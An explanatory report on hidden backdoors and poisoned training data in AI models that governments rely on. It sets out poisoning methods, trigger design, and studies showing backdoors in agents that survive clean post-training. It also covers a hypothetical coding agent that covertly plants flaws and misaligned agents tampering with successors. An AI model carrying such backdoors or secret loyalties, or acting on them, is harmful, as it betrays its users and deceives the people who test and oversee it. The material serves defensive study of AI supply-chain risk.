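# Undetected backdoors and supply-chain compromise in a nation's own AI systems

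## What is a hidden backdoor in an AI system, and why would a state care?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a system and that stays dormant until a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs. Security engineers have dealt with backdoors in ordinary software for decades. The problem is different in AI because a model learns its behaviour from examples, not from instructions that programmers write line by line. Someone who can slip in examples or alter the finished model can change what it later does, and may leave nothing an inspector could read.

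States have reason to care because armed forces, intelligence agencies and ministries now use a few such models for a good deal of their daily work. If a rival secretly altered one of these models, it could make the model fail, or work against the government using it, when the rival chose. The government would probably consider the model a strength until that happened.

### How developers build a language model

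A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Numbers called weights determine how it behaves, and a large model has many billions of them. The weights start out random, so the model produces gibberish at first. Training then adjusts them.

The first stage is pre-training. The developer collects enormous amounts of text and computer code, much of it from the public internet, and has the model predict each next fragment from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and some ability to program. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to put material into this process. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rate this as the easy way in, since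 it requires no access to the company. It is also imprecise, because the attacker cannot know whether the material will get past the developer's filters, be selected for training, or change the model in the intended way.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers then post-train it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. They first train it on good sample answers, then reward it for attempts that people or other programs rate highly. Post-training includes safety training, which aims to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. Most of this data is private, so an attacker generally needs an insider or a stolen login. That access also lets the attacker study the data filters first, which Banerjee and Aarne think may raise the chance of success. They also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than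 public data, because companies expect less trouble from their own staff than from the open internet. Outsiders can influence post-training in a limited way if the developer trains on ratings from ordinary users.

In the last stage, deployment, the developer copies the weights to servers and connects the model to tools. A model that can search files, run commands and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one is called an agent, and a fault in an agent affects what it does as well as what it writes. An intruder who reached the stored weights could replace the whole set with a doctored one. Banerjee and Aarne take such swaps seriously and recommend digital signatures that would expose them. They are less worried about crude damage to the weights, because developers save copies throughout training and log the error of each, so a sudden drop in quality would stand out.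 The model runs on software libraries and chips, which outsiders also make. The system's supply chain is all of this, together with the data, services and people involved.

### A toy example

Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about cooking. Its software collects millions of web pages for training, including some from a prankster in which every cooking question that mentions a lighthouse is answered in rhyme. The finished model answers the testers' questions in ordinary prose and passes every test, because none of the questions mentions a lighthouse. Later, a user who mentions a lighthouse while asking how long to boil an egg gets an answer in rhyme.

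The prankster's pages are an example of data poisoning, which means placing material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The mention of a lighthouse is the trigger, and the switch to rhyme is the backdoor. The model lacks integrity, meaning freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. A thief who copies the weights breaches their secrecy but not the model's integrity, because the owner's model still works as before.

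A programmer could build the same prank into an ordinary recipe app with one instruction to reply in verse if the question contains "lighthouse". A reviewer who reads the code can find that instruction and delete it without affecting the rest of the app. An analyst who has only the machine-readable version can still recover the instructions. The trained model contains no such line. Its link between lighthouses and rhyme is spread across a great many weights, which also help it write about eggs. An inspector learns nothing by reading the weights one at a time. Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoned examples leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system".

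A code reviewer knows what a complete inspection of a program would involve, but nobody can yet specify one for a large AI model. This difference is easy to exaggerate, since a software backdoor can also go unnoticed among millions of lines of code, and researchers do have ways of probing a model's weights.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion, according to what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less capable as an agent, or wasteful of computing power. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The mildest subversion in their scheme is a steady political slant, such as a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party. Backdoors are more severe, such as one that makes a coding model introduce subtle flaws when it is working on government software. The most severe is a secret loyalty, a planted and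 undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, which does not require a trigger.

For a government that tests what it buys, how consistently a fault appears matters more than what the attacker wanted. A sabotaged model does badly on ordinary benchmarks, and asking a slanted one enough political questions reveals its slant, though removing the slant or agreeing on what neutral would mean is harder. A backdoored model shows neither fault until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that performs normally in trials but fails to engage the enemy's vehicles in battle. The effect is sabotage, but they class it as a backdoor because the drone fails only under certain conditions, which is also why a trial would probably miss the fault.

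### Who might try

The study lists four kinds of attacker, including misaligned AI agents, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended.

| Attacker | Means | Constraints | Banerjee and Aarne's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Large budgets, long operations, unpublished software flaws, recruited insiders | Diplomatic cost and retaliation if caught; a finite stock of unpublished flaws | Most likely to attack |
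| Insiders | Legitimate access, knowledge of gaps in monitoring | Prosecution and civil liability; the limits of one person's access and skill | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI agents | Work on the developer's own code and on training later models | The model's ability; the developer's safeguards | Plausible in the near future |
| Terrorist organisations | Crude poisoning of public data | Little money, modest skill, prosecution or military retaliation | Moderately likely to try, less likely than states to succeed |

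They leave out criminal gangs, on the ground that ransomware and theft pay better for less effort.

For a government worried about a rival, states and insiders are often the same threat, because an intelligence service can recruit an employee instead of relying on the clumsier method of poisoning from outside. The risk also depends on the insider's seniority, since engineers have direct access to data and weights, while executives can override security controls and pass off unusual access as business. The estimate for AI agents is the most likely to become outdated. Banerjee and Aarne judged that then-current models probably lacked the ability to tamper with a successor, but by April 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that it credited with finding thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

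These estimates are judgements about attackers' motive and means, and are not based on a count of past attacks. The motive grows as governments hand more work to AI systems.

### How far governments already rely on AI

Published figures show how widely the US military uses the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In the same article, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

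Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to attempt sabotage yet, partly because AI was not yet instrumental in developing weapons. They expected that to change once AI became central to weapons and their development, and using AI to select targets at Maven's scale is already close to that point.

AI has spread even faster in office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, opened in December 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel, and about half a million of them used it nearly every day, an official told a conference (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Another official said it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. Staff had built 100,000 agents on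 the portal by April, and the department plans to extend frontier models, the most capable ones available, across its secret and top-secret networks.

The number of users can overstate the portal's importance, though, since many of those millions of people may use it for little that matters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's claim that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

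Intelligence agencies use AI on a smaller scale, but each use carries higher stakes. The CIA's deputy director said in the speech covered by Defense One that the agency ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and has used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were both using AI in 2024. The CIA now plans AI "coworkers" that will help to draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards. An assistant that consistently understated a rival's strength would distort those judgements. DiMolfetta's *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, is looking to AI for analysis that takes people days or weeks.

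Across the wider federal government, the official inventory lists 3,611 AI uses in 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that only 1,818 of them had reached a pilot or deployment. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that agencies compile these lists themselves and that some offices are unsure what belongs on them, so the total is rough.

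### One model in many places

Copies of a model are identical, so a backdoor in the original is present in every copy, and the same trigger works on all of them. By contrast, an intruder who breaks into one computer must do more work to reach the next, and risks discovery again in doing so.

If 100 offices each use a separately built system, and each system has a 1% chance of being compromised, then on average one office has a compromised system, and the chance that all 100 do is vanishingly small. If all 100 offices use the same model, again with a 1% chance of compromise, the average is still one office, but there is now a 1% chance that every office is compromised and a 99% chance that none is. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component or an origin. Sharing a model also makes second opinions less reliable, since two analysts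 who consult it may receive the same planted error and take their agreement for confirmation.

Banerjee and Aarne open their study with an invented case of this kind, set in 2028, when AI writes nearly all new American software. Chinese intelligence subverts a single coding agent, which then plants flaws at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the software. The company discovers the tampering nine months later, but withdrawing the agent does not solve the problem, because everything it wrote is still running and nobody can tell the good code from the bad. The scenario assumes the attackers have a good deal of luck with the company's filters, but the difficulty of recovery does not depend on that luck.

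The Pentagon has learned the risk of depending on one AI supplier, though not through an attack. In September 2026 its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's, and called that a mistake. Vincent reported that the department was then moving its classified work to several other suppliers after a quarrel with Anthropic over limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department had formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but the quarrel was about permitted uses, not tampering. Using several suppliers is safer than using one, provided that their models do not share poisoned data or another compromised component. But the department is also running its models on fewer platforms. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced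 "six, eight, ten" older systems.

A careful government will test a model before relying on it, but tests can miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one question out of a billion, testers who ask a million random questions have about a one in a thousand chance of hitting it. They would almost certainly get a clean result whether or not the backdoor was there. Real testers can do better than random questions. How confident a state should be in a system that has passed its tests, and in any advantage the system gives it over a rival, depends on how much better they can do.

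## Has anything like this happened?

States have tampered with ordinary technology that other governments relied on, in some cases for decades. The public evidence about AI models is much thinner. Researchers have pointed to two incidents from 2025, both involving the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, but neither is a confirmed act of any state. Other suspicions are unproven, such as Chinese regulators' concern that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Such suspicions can go unresolved for decades before they are confirmed or disproved.

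### Crypto AG

Miller (2020) reported in *The intelligence coup of the century*, for the Washington Post, that the Swiss company Crypto AG had sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company from 1970. They had a say in whom it hired and where it sold, and they weakened the encryption so they could read customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, fearing exposure, and the CIA bought its share and continued the operation until 2018. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded.

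Customers could not have noticed the weakness by using the machine, because it scrambled and unscrambled messages just as a secure one would. Friendly and hostile governments alike wrongly assumed that a company from a neutral country was itself neutral. Miller writes that the West Germans were often aghast at how readily the Americans spied on allies.

Some people did suspect the company, and the Swiss authorities looked into it twice, according to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and had ordered weaknesses built into its export machines. The army's signals office proposed to obtain a suspect machine from abroad and examine it, but only got one, from a neighbouring country, in 1982. A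 year later the office reported that it could neither prove the charge nor conclusively refute it. The circuits did not match the user manual, which was suspicious but could have had an innocent cause. The office then concentrated on the machines that Switzerland itself used.

The second inquiry followed the arrest of a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in Iran in 1992. Bühler did not know that the machines were rigged. After nine months in prison he came home, the company dismissed him, and the press took up the story. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two described tampering and the rest had just heard rumours, so the police closed the inquiry in 1995. By then the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the rigging for more than a year. It was collecting technical details of the weak machines so that it could break their encryption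 too, and it kept this from the country's political leaders.

Proof reached the public in February 2020, when the Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation. GPDel has no doubt that the document is authentic, although it found errors in its account of Switzerland. Schneier (2020) remarked in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that this wasn't really news, since people had long known that the company rigged its equipment for the Americans. But Miller writes that no customer ever knew who owned the company. Both can be right, because a customer could distrust the machines without knowing about the CIA. The Soviet Union and China distrusted them enough never to buy one. But many governments went on buying after the Bühler affair, and more than a dozen countries were still using the company's products in 2020.

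The Swiss engineers had a complete machine, its manual and perhaps a year to study it, and they still could not settle the question. A government examining a large AI model has the weights, if the supplier hands them over, but no equivalent of a circuit diagram to compare them with.

### Stuxnet, SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

Stuxnet was a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It took over the centrifuges' controllers and showed normal readings while it damaged the machines, so the operators had reason to blame faulty parts or their own errors. An early version was in circulation by 2007, but nobody identified the program until June 2010, when a Belarusian security company examined computers in Iran that kept restarting. By then it had spread well beyond the plant. Journalists citing officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel,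 though neither government has formally acknowledged it.

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps administrators monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system the company used to build Orion and added its own code to updates that went out from March 2020. About 18,000 customers installed one. The Russians then went further into the networks of a much smaller group, which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The operation lasted until December, when the security firm FireEye, one of the victims, traced its own break-in to Orion.

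SolarWinds' customers believed that an update with the company's digital signature was safe to install. The signature was genuine, because the Russians had altered the software before the company signed it. The signatures that Banerjee and Aarne recommend for model weights would have the same limit. They would show if the weights were swapped after signing, but a developer who unknowingly trained a poisoned model would still sign it.

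Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water systems, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with important US bases. Microsoft and the US government made the campaign public in May 2023. In February 2024, US agencies said the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. It usually got in through security flaws in equipment connected to the internet, such as routers and firewalls. Once inside, it used stolen logins and the administrative tools already on the victims' computers, so its activity looked like maintenance, and a network could be compromised even if its operators found no malicious software. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis or war, because most of them held little worth spying on. China denies involvement.

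Volt Typhoon had to maintain its access to the systems it broke into, whereas a backdoor in a model needs no upkeep. But a state that planted a backdoor in a rival's military AI would have much the same purpose, and the backdoor would also have to go unnoticed through years of peace. Banerjee and Aarne expect states to sabotage AI once weapons depend on it, partly because of precedents such as Stuxnet.

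### Two incidents involving DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Within weeks, someone claimed that it had been poisoned.

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a researcher who publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Pliny had put jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public code repository. DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its restrictions when a user asked it to follow Pliny's example, even with no connection to the internet. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) concluded that DeepSeek's training data had included the repository and that R1 had learned the jailbreaks from it. They add that a member of their circle had predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

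This is a fairly weak inference. Figueroa and Pliny give no success rate, and they did not try the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's or on a model trained before the repository existed. R1 may have had weak safeguards that many prompts could defeat. Or it may have learned Pliny's reputation from other web pages, which would be enough to infer what the user wanted. Pliny also wrote the text that supposedly did the poisoning.

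Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless treat the case as settled, writing that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model. The repository was plausibly in R1's training data, since developers collect public code in bulk, but nobody has shown that this is why the trick worked. Even if it is, any user could perform the trick, whereas an intelligence service would want a trigger that only it knew.

The evidence for the second incident comes from a proper experiment. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions that differed only in what they said about the customer. It ran each version five times, for 30,250 answers in all, and had another language model grade the code's security. When the prompt did not mention a customer, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable to attack.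 When it said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% were. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to less secure code, though they were irrelevant to the tasks.

CrowdStrike describes the Tibet result as an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is 43%, or about eight more flawed answers per hundred. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so R1 wrote 68 flawed ones for the Tibetan customer, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, a gap of that size could appear by chance in a few of the 121 versions, and CrowdStrike does not say whether it accounted for this. The grading is a smaller concern, because a person checked 85 of the grades and found the grading model right 91% of the time, and random mistakes would tend to shrink a difference between prompts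 rather than create one.

Luck does not explain all of CrowdStrike's results, though. CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group, and every version had severe security holes. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder holes. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. A smaller model trained on R1's answers had the same biases, often stronger, which suggests such flaws can pass from one model to the next.

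CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this led the model to associate certain groups with something bad, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. If that is what happened, nobody planted the flaw, so it is not strictly a backdoor. But a power company in Tibet would still get less secure code, and an attacker who had read the study would know where to look for vulnerabilities.

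Neither incident is a confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor in a deployed AI model. Banerjee and Aarne's example of an attack "in the wild" is Pliny's, which was the work of one person. Criminals have also put malicious code into software packages that AI developers use, but these attacks target the developers' computers and don't change what the model has learned.

### Two suspicions about the NSA

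American cryptography offers a useful comparison, because people suspected the National Security Agency of rigging two different standards and were right about only one.

The NSA rigged Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method for generating random numbers. Encryption depends on such numbers, and anyone who can predict them can read the messages. The US standards agency, NIST, published the method in 2006. Its output depends on two fixed constants, and in 2007 two Microsoft engineers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that links them. With that number and a short stretch of output, an eavesdropper could predict all later output. The engineers could not show that anyone had the number. In September 2013, newspapers working from Edward Snowden's leaked documents reported that the NSA had planted the weakness and was spending $250 million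 a year to influence commercial products. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it.

A state that plants a backdoor risks someone else using it. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised changes in its firewalls. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced one of the constants in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG to exploit the same weakness themselves.

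The other suspicion concerned the elliptic curves in a standard for digital signatures that NIST adopted in 2000. These signatures are only as secure as the curve behind them. To show that nobody had picked the curves for a hidden flaw, the designers derived each one from a starting number, the seed, by a scrambling process that nobody can run backwards. But someone could still have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA supplied the seeds and, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), did not explain where they came from. The best available story was that an NSA employee had made them from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise.

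The NSA had also made most of the other choices, which added to the suspicion. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange list them in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), from the prime numbers used to define the curves to the signature method. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes were less worried. In their history of the affair, *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, they argue that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that other cryptographers had failed to find in 15 years of looking. Bernstein and Lange replied in 2017 by describing how the NSA could have chosen a weak curve if a certain class of weak curves existed.

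Anthropic settled most of this in October 2026, when one of its models found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time of day. Valsorda (2026), a cryptographer who had organised a reward for the answer, rebuilt the procedure in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, got the same seeds, and worked out how much room the procedure left for cheating. The method that Bernstein and Lange described needed 70 bits of freedom, or roughly a thousand billion billion seeds to choose from. If the NSA could have started the generator at any second of 1997 or 1998, which gives about 63 million starting points, and then taken any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had about a billion options (30 bits), a trillion times too few for that method.

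The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the rest were skipped. Valsorda suspects a bug or a quirk of the program. The allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover whatever the reason was. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over the main alternative, which Bernstein designed.

Both cases involved the same agency and the same kind of secrecy, so an outsider could not have used either to tell which suspicion was right. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had good reason to distrust the curves once they knew about Dual_EC_DRBG. The technical evidence was a better guide. By 2007 anyone could check that Dual_EC_DRBG had a place for a secret key, while the case against the curves always depended on a weakness that nobody had found. The accusers' motives are a poorer guide, because someone with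 an interest in an accusation can still be right. Koblitz and Menezes recount that in the early 1990s supporters of RSA, a patented rival method, accused the NSA of putting a back door in an earlier signature standard. Those supporters had a commercial reason to make the accusation, and Bernstein had a competing curve.

### How often does this happen?

These cases show that states will go to great trouble to compromise a rival's technology and will wait years for the benefit. They cannot show how often this happens, because the share of operations that become public is unknown. Suppose that ten have become public. The total would be about 20 if half of all operations eventually come to light, but about 200 if only one in 20 does.

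Luck often played a large part in discovery. Stuxnet was discovered because it spread too far, and the SolarWinds intrusion because the intruders broke into a company that investigates break-ins. The details of Crypto AG are public because someone leaked the CIA's history of the operation after it had ended. GPDel considers it a stroke of luck that the Swiss files survived. The Swiss intelligence service was still destroying records from foreign partners between 2011 and 2014. No buyer in the four operations found the problem in a routine check before using the product.

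Counting accusations would overstate how often this has happened. The elliptic curves were under suspicion for 25 years, and Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged trust in sound cryptography. A government that dropped every product under suspicion would have given up the curves as well as Dual_EC_DRBG, and the replacements might have been worse.

The lack of a confirmed state backdoor in an AI model is only weak reassurance, because governments have used these models widely for only a short time. The SolarWinds operation went undetected for nine months, Volt Typhoon for at least five years in some networks, and Crypto AG for half a century. An AI case might also be hard to recognise. CrowdStrike had R1's weights and 30,250 of its answers but could not say for certain why the code got worse.

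Such cases may also be rarer in AI than this history suggests. Volt Typhoon got into American power and water systems through flaws in ordinary network equipment, and a state that can do that may see little point in poisoning a model and hoping the right ministry adopts it. That depends on how hard poisoning is and how reliably it produces the behaviour the attacker wants.

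## How can poisoned training data plant a backdoor?

A model learns any pattern that helps it predict its training data, whether or not the developer wanted it to. Researchers have used this to plant backdoors in image classifiers, chatbots and agents, in one case with only 250 documents. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers poisoned their own training data. An outside attacker has to poison somebody else's, which is much harder.

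### Why the model still seems normal

In the cooking example, most training pages are in prose, but the prankster's pages rhyme. The model can reduce its prediction error on those pages, while barely increasing it elsewhere, by making rhyme more likely whenever a lighthouse is mentioned.

A much simplified model has two weights, a and b. Its tendency to rhyme is a + b × t, where t is 1 if the question mentions a lighthouse and 0 if it does not. Training on the ordinary pages, which all have t = 0, moves a towards zero and does not change b. Training on the prankster's pages, which have t = 1, raises b. When a tester asks an ordinary question, t is 0, so b has no effect and the model answers as an unpoisoned one would. A real model does not separate ordinary and triggered behaviour so neatly, but its billions of weights can store a great many rare associations.

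A useful model has to learn from few examples, because much of what it knows is rare. The name of a small town's mayor may appear on only a handful of pages. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoors in neural networks, pointed out that part of a network's purpose is to recognise inputs with some property and treat them differently. A developer probably could not remove a model's ability to learn backdoors without making it much less useful.

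A few poisoned examples can plant a backdoor even when good examples far outnumber them. The poisoned examples all push the model's weights in the same direction, whereas random errors push them in different directions and mostly cancel out. Ordinary data does little to correct the effect because the trigger hardly ever appears in it.

### From road signs to the open web

Gu and his co-authors were worried about companies that paid someone else to train their models or downloaded finished ones. They trained a network to read American road signs, with a backdoor that made it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a particular sticker was on it. On images without the sticker, accuracy fell by less than 1%. A customer would normally accept a network that scored well enough on a set of test images. The test images have no stickers, so this network would pass.

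The researchers then retrained the network to read Swedish signs, as a customer might do with a downloaded model. The retrained network was on average 25% less accurate when the trigger was present, so part of the backdoor had survived the change of task. But the attacker in this experiment had carried out all of the original training, and so had much more control than someone who can only post material online.

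By 2023, hundreds of papers had studied what poisoned data could do to a model, and most assumed that an attacker could get the data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They looked at ten image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloaded the images afresh. The image at an address can change after the compiler of the list has looked at it. They calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60. The datasets had about 400 million and 700 million images, so that share comes to about 40,000 or 70,000 images. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning a share that small.

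Carlini and colleagues did not poison any data themselves and knew of no case of anyone poisoning a dataset of this kind. They told the maintainers about the weakness, and six of the ten datasets adopted a check that each downloaded image matches the original. The check detects images changed after collection, but not material that was already poisoned when the compiler collected it. Their work also did not determine how much poisoned data it would take to compromise a large language model.

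### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a share of the training data. One earlier experiment on language models used 0.1%. If an attack's success depends on this share, an attacker needs more poison for larger models, because they train on more data, and the largest models are the safest.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the smallest trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250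 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor was harmless. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random words. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100, the backdoor did not work in any model.

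The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, because it trained on about 22 times as much text.

| Training data | Documents needed if the share must stay the same | Documents needed if the number stays the same | 250 documents as a share of the data |
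|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million weights) | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion weights) | about 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 20 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 417,000 | 250 | 0.000002% |

The last row is an extrapolation to a dataset 77 times larger than any in the experiment. If the pattern holds that far, larger training datasets help the attacker, because the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same while the number of web pages that could carry them grows.

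Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. They then poisoned fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. This second backdoor is closer to what an attacker would want, but planting it required access to data that companies usually keep private.

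In its own account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the 250-document result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or get round safety training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

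The study found that models with up to 13 billion weights needed about the same number of poisoned documents to learn to produce gibberish. An intelligence service would have limited use for this behaviour. It could spoil an analyst's work on a chosen subject, but the analyst would notice straight away. Banerjee and Aarne go further than this finding when they cite the study as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, and write that it suggests a small number of samples can poison models "of any size".

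### Whether larger models learn bad behaviour faster

Banerjee and Aarne's other evidence on size is better suited to the claim. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families. The models had 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and the poisoned sets included 25 to 100 bad ones. One kind of poison trained the model to answer harmful requests, another gave it a political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made it write insecure code under a certain condition.

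Larger models generally learned more of the harmful answers and bias from the same data. They also tended to learn more of the backdoor, but this trend was weaker, and a trend that strong would appear about 13% of the time if size made no difference. The team also tested OpenAI models, most of which did not learn the backdoor. GPT-4o mini partly learned it at the highest dose of poisoned data.

In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger versions learned less, not more. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend becomes statistically significant at most stages of training, but dropping a family because its results disagree is not a good test. Bowen and colleagues think the smallest Gemma 2 may have been unusually easy to poison, in which case the larger ones need no special explanation. They also note that even their lowest dose, 0.5%, could be far more than an attacker would achieve by posting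 material on the web.

### Poisoning an agent

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is easy to plant but also easy to spot, so a state would have more reason to worry about one that makes a model take a harmful action on a government computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether poisoning only the pre-training data could plant such a backdoor if the developer then did everything else properly. Earlier work on "sleeper agents" had shown backdoors surviving safety training, but the researchers had added those backdoors after pre-training.

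Hu's team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, up to 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used three more stages of training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. In these stages, the model imitated good examples, learned which of two answers people prefer, and practised computer tasks with a reward for success. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would let an attacker run any program on the user's machine.

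The backdoor survived all three stages. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the command in 92.0% of test cases after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. It rarely did so right after pre-training because it had not yet learned the format that agents use. The backdoor began to work once the clean training taught the model that format. A developer who tested the model only after pre-training would have seen little sign of the backdoor.

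Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor either. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. The poisoned models never issued the command on an ordinary set of computer tasks, and they issued it at most 0.06% of the time on test tasks without the trigger. Unpoisoned models never issued it.

The attack succeeded much more often on larger models. At the end of training, the success rates from the smallest to the largest of the three models were 13%, 52% and 93% with the more effective trigger, and 2%, 4% and 10.5% with the other. All three models were trained on the same poisoned data, so the difference must come from the models themselves. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but their evidence covers only three sizes, and the largest is small by current standards.

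The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if it issued the command even once. A 93% score on that measure is compatible with an average success rate of only 8% on a single attempt, although the true rate could be much higher. Hu and colleagues defend the measure because a working agent would come across the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for breaking into a network, but one success in many attempts would be less useful to a state that wanted a rival's system to fail on a particular day.

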